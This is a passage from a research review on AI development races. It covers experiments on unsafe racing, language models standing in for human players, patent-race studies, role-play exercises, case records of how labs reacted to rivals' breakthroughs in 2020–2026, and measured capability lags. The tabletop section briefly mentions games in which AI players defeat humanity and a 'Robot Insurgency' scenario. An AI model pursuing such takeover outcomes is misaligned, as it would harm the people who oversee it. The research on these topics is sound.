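| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With the 10% cap, unsafe work earns more points whatever the rival does. With the higher caps, two safe players do far better than two unsafe ones, but each still has a reason to get slightly ahead. Against a rival who always works safely, a single unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. Over nine rounds, playing one unsafe round creates only a 10% risk of a setback, even with the 90% cap, and raises average winnings from 59 points to about 99.

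The experiment recruited 471 people, and 340 finished. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful with the 90% cap than with the 60% cap. They also predicted that people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would influence how often they worked unsafely. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people worked unsafely 56% of the time with either cap.

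The rate was 64% with the 10% cap, but this is weak evidence that people responded to the lower risk. The researchers added that condition later, and 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two conditions. After they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the caps were too small to distinguish from chance.

People responded much more clearly to what their rivals did. The odds that a player would work unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For someone who would otherwise work unsafely 45% of the time, that raises the rate to about 66%.

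The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had worked safely in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of making an unsafe choice by about 26%, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely significant at the usual threshold, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, however, each step ahead raised the estimated odds of another by about a fifth.

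Both findings came from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. They also describe associations rather than causes, because each choice depends on both players' earlier choices. A player could fall behind only if the rival had worked unsafely more often, so it is hard to separate a reaction to losing from a reaction to the rival's unsafe work. An experiment could separate the two by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

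The game also differs from the models in which one disaster harms everyone, because a setback hurts only the winner. Players therefore had no reason to fear a reckless rival except that they might lose to it. The game includes nothing like a breakthrough that changes what players believe is possible.

### Language models in the same race

Studying races would be much cheaper if language models could stand in for people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player game, each against copies of itself. Several were small versions built for speed and low cost. The team compared 60 players from each model with the 340 people who had finished the original experiment.

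Over the first five rounds, people worked unsafely 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The next table shows how five of the models responded to the cap. Its figures for people leave out the first round, and each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

| Player | Unsafe with a 10% cap | Unsafe with a 60% cap | Unsafe with a 90% cap |
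|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The three Gemini models responded to the risk more consistently than people did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was even more consistent, working unsafely in nearly every round when the cap was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

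A model can work unsafely about as often as people do but still play differently. GPT-5.4-nano worked unsafely 54% of the time, almost the same as people. But when Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closer to people on this measure, at 51%, but it worked unsafely only 22% of the time.

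People also varied much more than the models did. The researchers sorted all the players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Just three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. A researcher who used GPT-5-nano as a stand-in for people might conclude that almost no one cuts corners in a race, while one who used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite might conclude that almost everyone does.

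The wording of the instructions can also change the results. Pham and colleagues told models that they were playing an executive with one of six levels of appetite for risk, from cautious to risk-loving. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the rate of unsafe work by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk made almost no difference, so these instructions act more like orders than like personality traits.

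The version with three to five players used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, in 180 races. GPT-5-nano worked unsafely 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model's rate of unsafe work rose steadily with the number of players. Adding a player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the results don't isolate the effect of extra competition.

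Without a personality in its instructions, GPT-5-nano worked unsafely more often when it was behind, 33% of the time in last place compared with 20% in the lead. With a risk-loving personality, it worked unsafely more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is a selection effect, because players who often work unsafely move faster and so are more likely to be in the lead. The same effect may be present in the human results.

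A model may also make legal moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Qwen was not one of the seven models in the main comparison and is much weaker than the best of them, so its failure is weak evidence of how well they understood the game. Still, the result shows why researchers should check a model's understanding before inferring a strategy from its choices.

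### Whether leaders invest more than followers

Patent-race experiments measure how much players invest and leave out safety. In theory, a leader usually invests more than a follower. *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested this prediction using Harris and Vickers's model, which combines luck with strategy. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps when the followers were far behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. Tied players invested more near the finish, as predicted, but investment generally tended to rise with progress.

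In the experiment by Kassab and Xie, the leader invested more. They had 94 people play 470 races in which luck played no part. The first player to collect 16 points of knowledge won a prize of 20. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2, or two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each received an extra point, which represented knowledge spilling over from the rival.

According to the theory, a follower two or more points behind should quit at once, and the leader should then buy one point a round until it wins. Level players should buy two. In the longer races, people bought an average of 1.65 points when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind, and the order was the same in the shorter races. This order matches the theory, but followers kept going when they should have quit, and leaders spent more than they needed to.

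Followers gained little by persisting, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Followers bought less in the second half of each session, which suggests some of their persistence came from inexperience. In sessions that began with the shorter races, for example, their average purchase fell from 0.97 points to 0.59. Developers racing to AGI would have no practice rounds, so they may behave more like inexperienced players.

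Staying in the race also cost a follower in this experiment only one point a round, or 1% of the prize, whereas an AI developer may need billions of dollars. The result is evidence against the preemption models' prediction that a small lead will drive rivals out, but it doesn't show how long a company would keep paying.

Players put in more effort after rounds in which both had invested and received the extra point. Kassab and Xie estimate the difference at about one point a round for followers. This fits the idea that spillovers encourage pursuit, but players received the extra point only if both were already investing, so the estimate partly reflects people who invested in every round.

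The two experiments may disagree about leaders because luck affected progress differently in each. When progress depends partly on chance, a follower who is slightly behind might still overtake the leader, so it has a reason to match the leader's spending. In Kassab and Xie's game, a follower could catch up only by outspending the leader. But the experiments also differ in other ways, and neither varied the amount of luck to test this explanation.

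Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players in a race could invest together or separately. Players were more likely to cooperate if they started level, as the theory predicted, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. If developers behave the same way, an agreement between equals would be easiest to reach early and would come under the most strain when AGI looked close.

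Players in these races know that the finish line can be reached, so the experiments can't test Choi's idea that a rival's success encourages firms that had doubted the goal was achievable. A suitable test would give two groups a task that might be impossible and tell only one group that somebody had solved it.

### What players do in role-play exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies and others, and a facilitator decides what their moves lead to. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about the AI race, in which players represent the United States, China, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The people who run it report that races destabilise play, and that players repeatedly negotiate international agreements and then find them hard to keep.

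The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, runs role-playing games that last six hours or more. One participant played two games with different assumptions about which government feared AI most. In the first, a competent and very worried American government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the competent and worried one, and it considered American dominance as unacceptable as human extinction. The other players behaved roughly as their real counterparts might, and the AIs won easily. The participant thought China had much less leverage than the United States.

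This contrast suggests that a pause may depend on whether the country that wants it has the power to bring others along. However, each scenario set the worried government's attitude in advance, so the games provide no evidence about how likely a government is to adopt that attitude. With one game of each kind, the difference could also come from the players, the goals the AI player happened to draw, or the facilitator's rulings. Another participant in an AI Futures game complained that the game master had too little time to judge creative strategies.

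Exercises run by research institutes are also limited by small samples. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario at RAND, an American policy research organisation. The players acted as a National Security Council committee and recommended a response for the US government. Such an exercise can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but no team plays a rival developer, so it doesn't show how rivals might react to a breakthrough.

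In the laboratory race, 173 pairs played by the same rules and the researchers changed only the cap on the risk, so they could discover that their prediction was wrong. Many things vary at once in a tabletop game, and the outcome depends partly on what the facilitator believes about AI. If players race in most games, the cause may be human nature, the scenario, or a facilitator who rewards speed.

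Exercises are better suited to finding moves that the designer of a simple game would not have thought to include. A player in the laboratory race can only work safely or unsafely, and can't propose a treaty, steal a model or hide a result. To learn how often a rival's breakthrough prompts each of these moves, organisers would need to run one scenario many times, with the same rules for judging moves, and announce the breakthrough in only half the games.

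## Case records: how AI developers reacted to each other's breakthroughs, 2020–2026

The evidence on how AI companies react to each other's breakthroughs comes from release dates, leaked memos, interviews and the companies' own accounts, because nobody can rerun the industry's history with a breakthrough left out. These sources usually show what a company did and when, but rarely why it did it.

### Why quick follow-ups can mislead

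Companies release models so often that many releases closely follow a rival's by chance, so timing alone doesn't show that one company reacted to another. Suppose five developers each release a notable model every 60 days on average, at random and independently of the others. After any one release, a particular rival has about a 21% chance of releasing a model within two weeks, and there is about a 61% chance that at least one of the four rivals will.

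Release dates are also weak evidence of when the work began. A large model takes months to build, so a company that responds to a rival within weeks has usually changed the release date of something it already had. Two companies may also advance together because their researchers read the same papers or because both got faster chips around the same time.

Better evidence comes from plans that changed after the signal, such as a postponed product or a team that switched projects. A company's own admission also helps, especially if it makes the company look worse. The table sets out six cases by these standards.

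| Signal | What rivals did | Time to a comparable result | Evidence that the signal caused the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Several companies built models of similar size | 7 months to 2 years | Strong for Meta, weaker for the others |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google released Bard | 16 weeks | Strong |
| o1, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek released R1 | 10 weeks for a preview, 4 months for the full model | Moderate |
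| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI changed its priorities and released GPT-5.2 | 23 days | Strong for the priorities, weak for the model |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | OpenAI expanded an access programme | Unclear, since the response was not a model | Weak |
| Rumour of a mathematical proof, 1 September 2026 | OpenAI set its agents on the same kind of problem | 4 days | Strong, by OpenAI's own account |

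### From GPT-3 to GPT-5.2

Ben Cottier traced how GPT-3's capabilities spread in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a set of case studies for the research group Rethink Priorities. Huawei published a model of similar size 11 months after GPT-3. Meta's OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to match GPT-3, took almost two years. DeepMind finished training a larger model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, but did not publish it until 18 months after GPT-3, so the publication date overstates how long DeepMind took to respond.

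Cottier concluded that the cost of computing power was the biggest obstacle for developers that followed GPT-3 with similar models, and that a shortage of people with the right expertise was the second biggest. Most of these developers were already working on language models and made them larger, so GPT-3 may have encouraged them without giving them the idea. Meta is the clearest case of a reaction because its researchers said they were trying to match GPT-3.

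ChatGPT brought a faster response. Three weeks after its release, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", although Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said he had not issued one himself. Google moved staff onto chatbots, announced Bard in February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had shown publicly in 2021, so the 16 weeks measure how quickly Google could turn existing research into a product once a rival had found a large audience for one.

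DeepSeek's response to o1 is harder to interpret. Its R1 paper credits o1 with showing that longer chains of reasoning improve a model's answers, and compares the two models' scores, so DeepSeek was clearly aiming to compete with o1 by the time it finished R1. Yet an important part of R1's training was a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek had published in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. DeepSeek may have learned from o1 mainly that the method was worth using on a much larger scale.

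OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 shows how a company can react to a rival without building anything new. Google released the model on 18 November 2025, and it quickly took first place on several public leaderboards. On 1 December, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" over the quality of ChatGPT. He postponed work on advertising, on agents for shopping and health, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. Ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which beat Gemini 3 on several tests.

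OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.2 in the ten days between its code red and the release. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model had been in the works for many months. She said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason the model came out that week. OpenAI had a motive to say so, because rushing out a model would have made it look careless. But The Verge had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI moved the release up from later in December under pressure from Google.

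Simo's statement and The Verge's report conflict only over the date. Under either account, OpenAI might have released the model that winter anyway. The postponed products are better evidence of a reaction, because OpenAI gave up or delayed revenue to concentrate on the product that Google threatened.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026 was unusual because rivals learned of a breakthrough in a model they could not use. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and published summaries of its benchmark results. It withheld the model from general release and shared the details of unrepaired flaws only with people who could fix them. It also started Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems.

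Altman described the presentation as "fear-based marketing" in an interview. Shortly afterwards OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme, which gives vetted security specialists more capable tools than the public gets. Ding notes that OpenAI had been running the programme since February. Anthropic's announcement of Glasswing therefore can't explain why the programme existed. The announcement may have prompted the expansion, but OpenAI could also have planned in February to start small and add users in the spring.

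Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. An internal OpenAI plan from March could show whether the schedule changed, but not whether OpenAI was reacting to the benchmark results or to the warning.

Restricting the model did make distillation an unlikely explanation for any later catch-up, because rivals had no easy access to its outputs.

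### The Navier–Stokes problem

The best-documented reaction of the period concerns mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official statement of the problem has four versions. The flow always stays smooth in A and B but can break down in C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

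Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found an unusual approach to C and D. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into a cascade that breaks down. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). But the outside force in their construction was not smooth, so the method did not meet the prize's requirements.

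Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, set out to make the force smooth. Buckmaster described the work as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. They relied heavily on AI from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), their paper with a co-author on a related fluid equation, reports that Claude picked out the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduced its argument. The three then used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write most of the text.

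Progress was slow for most of a year. Then in mid-August 2026 the pair obtained a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They planned to turn the almost unreadable AI-generated argument into a proper paper before announcing the result.

#### The rumour

Word got out in garbled form. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of public posts about the episode, includes an attempt by Elliot Glazer of the research group Epoch AI to trace the story. Glazer first heard, third-hand from an OpenAI employee, that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. A few days later, the story was that it had solved two. Glazer eventually learned that the original version was that Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, to be true.

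Almost all of this rumour was wrong. The pair had solved a problem about the Euler equations, and their proof showed a breakdown, not smoothness as rumoured. The work also wasn't an Anthropic project.

#### OpenAI's effort

OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. It had started training a new internal model four days earlier, which was already doing far better on mathematical tests than its predecessors. OpenAI gives both the rumour and the model as reasons for what it did next.

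It set groups of AI agents to work on every open Millennium problem, along with some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a saved copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove versions A and B while others worked on C and D.

One of the easier problems was whether the Euler equations can break down with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. It also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once proved version C, and with it D, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents.

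| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge finish checking their Euler proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training its new model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumour and launches its effort |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents prove that Navier–Stokes can break down |
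| 6 September | OpenAI finishes its Lean check, contacts the pair and speaks to Buckmaster twice |
| 7 September | Shortly before midnight, the pair publish the Euler proof and two related results |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

The scale was new as well as the speed. *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026), a note on ten earlier proofs by OpenAI's Astra model, reports a cost of less than $2,000 per problem. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of Navier–Stokes in the millions, at least several hundred times as much.

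#### Buckmaster's allegation and OpenAI's denial

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took its direction from his and Alpöge's unpublished work. According to Scientific American, he believed that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and that the team turned to outside forces only after learning what the two were doing. He argued that hardly anyone else was following this route, and that a model given only the problem statement would not find it in a few days.

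He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the new model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts. He says OpenAI staff replied that the model did not look up user data, and that they did not answer when he asked again about training. But he said he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether it had used the pair's data, and was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It also said the proofs differed significantly. For the Euler equations, the results differed too, because the pair's proof needs an outside force and OpenAI's does not.

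Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, said at a press briefing, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." Howlett reports this denial in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* but also notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. Altman wrote, after seeing the pair's work, that the approaches appeared to be different.

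The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI proposed to share the credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck pushed to remove Alpöge as an author of a paper because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations circulating about him "false and inflammatory" and said he had followed academic norms. OpenAI says it offered a simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. At the time, OpenAI thought the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes.

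#### News, hints and copying

Mills reports that Altman wrote that OpenAI had heard Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and "we were curious if ours could do it too". This is unusually direct evidence that news of a rival's breakthrough can prompt a developer to attempt the same thing, and it shows that the news need not be true to have that effect. OpenAI succeeded, unlike most of the laboratories that pursued cold fusion, because its goal happened to be achievable.

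A hint about the method would have helped OpenAI much more than the rumour it describes. If its staff had heard that the pair were using a smooth outside force, they could have directed more agents to versions C and D. There is a little evidence that they did hear such a hint. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI had pursued a path based partly on "rumors of a strategy that might work". Bryan is an outsider, but he was defending OpenAI against the charge that it had trained on the pair's data.

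OpenAI's account offers another explanation. Versions C and D explicitly allow a smooth force, so any agent looking for a breakdown could see that option. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and the agents could read papers online. OpenAI also says that it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because its own agents had solved the Euler problem. An organisation that can try every version at once has less need for a hint about which to choose.

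Copying would also require that the pair's unpublished mathematics reached the model. It could have, because the pair used Codex and OpenAI's systems had therefore handled some of that work. Buckmaster later pointed out that the training run began after the pair found their result. But a run that began on 28 August may have used only older data, so the date does not show that the training data included their sessions.

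The similarity of the proofs is also inconclusive. Both groups built on the same published method, and Quanta Magazine describes the debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as clear in both cases. Alpöge's first impression was that OpenAI's proof looked more like another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had than like the one they published. That resemblance could suggest a leak, but it could equally mean that people and models extending the same method tend to find the same few ways forward.

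OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. If the prompts have reliable timestamps, they could show when OpenAI's staff first mentioned outside forces, and so whether a hint had influenced the search. Only the training data could show whether the model had learned from the pair's drafts.

#### Whether OpenAI would have done it anyway

OpenAI had attempted hard mathematical problems before it heard the rumour. When it announced the ten Astra proofs, its researcher Noam Brown said it had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved any Millennium problems, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI would probably have tried its next model on the Millennium problems eventually, even without the rumour.

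This is close to the evidence that would support Choi's theory, in which a rival's success revives an effort that others had given up on. OpenAI returned to a kind of problem it had failed to solve, on the same day it heard a rumour that somebody else had succeeded. But by then it also had a much better model. The rumour raised its estimate of what was feasible and the model raised its chance of success, so either might have been enough to prompt the attempt. At most, the timing supports the claim that the rumour brought the attempt forward and perhaps made it larger.

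The 88 hours are also a poor measure of how long a follower needs to catch up. OpenAI's agents started from a published method and used a model that had already taken years of research and spending to develop. And they proved a harder result that the pair had not yet reached, rather than reproducing the pair's own.

The pursuit led Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were ahead, to publish their proof within days, although they had wanted weeks to write it up. Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper could "only be described as AI slop". Their haste fits the model of Bobtcheff and colleagues, since their risk of losing the credit rose suddenly when they learned that OpenAI knew about their work.

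### Mathematical results from October to December 2026

The exchange of results continued through the autumn:

- On 6 October, OpenAI announced a result on Stepanov determinants, a tool from number theory. That month it also released 706 significant results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop".
- On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof that Navier–Stokes can break down with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's.
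- On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude.
- On 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in a set of six papers.

Showing that one result in this list was a response to another requires evidence beyond their order, and that evidence differs from case to case. If each of three announcements were equally likely to come from either side, the two sides would alternate a quarter of the time by chance.

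The new Navier–Stokes proof came 73 days after OpenAI's. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) notes that Claude found it under the pair's guidance. They had a motive to outdo OpenAI, but they were already working toward such a proof. In September they said they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of the equations. By then other mathematicians could work from OpenAI's published argument, and *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) appeared the same month. Its title describes a direct follow-up to a known result, which links it to OpenAI's proof much more clearly than timing alone would.

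The Riemann proof may also have drawn on a rival's work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline of the discovery begins with OpenAI's announcement on 6 October and ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with a proof of a more general hypothesis. Alpöge also describes the argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov. If OpenAI's result supplied one of the ideas, Alpöge benefited from a method that a rival had published openly. That would have helped him even if he already believed the Riemann hypothesis was within reach.

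Curiosity about a rival's model had prompted a reaction in this direction before. In May 2026, OpenAI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. *ai 170 lack of executive order* mentions that Alpöge then tried Mythos on the same problem. His choice of a problem that OpenAI had just solved is evidence of a reaction. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's ten proofs, which Willison describes as its "turn to flex" a few days after Anthropic announced weaknesses that Claude had found in cryptography. The two projects concerned mostly different problems, and only their timing connects them.

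Two results by outsiders show that close timing between announcements is poor evidence that one prompted the research behind the other. Within three hours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's announcement in September, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech announced a result on the Euler equations by a different route. Her team had been working on it for much of the year. In November, hours after Alpöge released his Riemann proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Masullo had a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI. Masullo had been sharing it with other mathematicians for months, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In both cases the first announcement may have prompted the second, but the research had begun before either.

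The same distinction applies to OpenAI's December papers, which disprove the conjecture that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere must also match it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that a single exception is enough and that Lean verified one. The papers came two weeks after the Riemann proof. A few years ago, nobody could have started and finished such work in that time, so a reaction would have been impossible. Now that Navier–Stokes has been proved in four days, the timing no longer rules one out. But the short interval is not evidence of a reaction, and OpenAI may have begun the work long before 20 November.

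Published results also leave out failed attempts. Willison remarked that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. In September its agents also worked on the other open Millennium problems, including the Hodge conjecture, which had featured in the rumour, but the company announced a proof only for Navier–Stokes. If OpenAI had failed to solve that problem too, the public might never have learned that a rumour about Anthropic had started the search.

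## Measurements: how quickly followers catch up and by what routes

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed models by a similar amount, because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. The top American developers are so close together that the same methods can barely separate them.

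### How to turn test scores into months

Epoch AI calculates how far Chinese models lag American ones from its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds how long ago the best American model last scored the same or lower, counting scores within one point as equal. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, so the lag reached 14 months. From 2023 to 2025, the lag averaged seven months and never fell below four.

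A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. In mid-December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag was about eight months. A single release can then cut the lag by months, even if the follower's research has advanced at a steady pace.

Researchers combine the tests with item response theory, a method designed for exams. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used it to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−δ)</sup>), and researchers find the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results.

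On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 13 times as high. It would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving. CAISI put DeepSeek's lag at eight months because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

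Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. A small percentage gap can still mean a lag of many months, because scores bunch together once models can answer nearly everything on a test. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%.

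### Estimates from 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the independent commentator scaling01 estimated the model's lag in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The table lists these results alongside estimates from CAISI and Epoch AI.

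| Source and date | Follower and leader | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | General | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI (2026), May | Open and closed models | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
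| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | General | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Open and closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so its figures show the gap narrowing. Epoch AI's October figure is higher than AISI's July figure, but this doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

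The lag also depends on the skill. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months. On hacking, it matched an American model from February 2026, a lag of four months.

Three leading American developers released models in late 2025 that scored within four points of one another on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed with 150, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 three weeks after Gemini. At the early 2026 pace of eight points in four months, the four-point gap equals about two months of progress. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the three models is uncertain.

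### What can make a lag look too short or too long

Developers choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, its V4 model looked two months behind the best American models rather than eight. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar difference across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to a public test, or train on its questions by accident.

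Kimi K3's measured lag depends heavily on which benchmarks are used. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and its model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. But the list had no hacking tests and little difficult mathematics. On Epoch AI's hardest mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 scored below an OpenAI model that was seven months old. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on a popular index that gives more weight to agents and short coding tasks, compared with about five months on Epoch AI's index.

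News coverage can miss this distinction. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks after this estimate as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But Amodei was talking about hacking, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well below the newest American models at it.

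When a developer withholds a model, its rivals' lag looks shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Counting from February would add six weeks to the time any rival takes to match it. OpenAI also assessed the hacking abilities of its Astra model before releasing it.

Even a public breakthrough may not change the usual lag figure, which measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level and so excludes any progress the leader has made since. Kimi K3's score was far below the estimate for Mythos Preview, so its lag would have been the same if Mythos Preview had never existed.

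By extending the developers' trend lines, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Zhipu would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, nearly nine months after its announcement. The uncertainty ranges for the two companies run from 6.6 to 12.5 months. The forecast assumes that both companies keep improving at their recent pace.

Distillation also makes the figures harder to interpret. A follower that trains on a leader's outputs may do well on the skills those outputs display but worse on others. Its short lag depends on continued access to the leader's models, so it is a poor guide to how fast the follower could advance alone.

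### The British hacking tests

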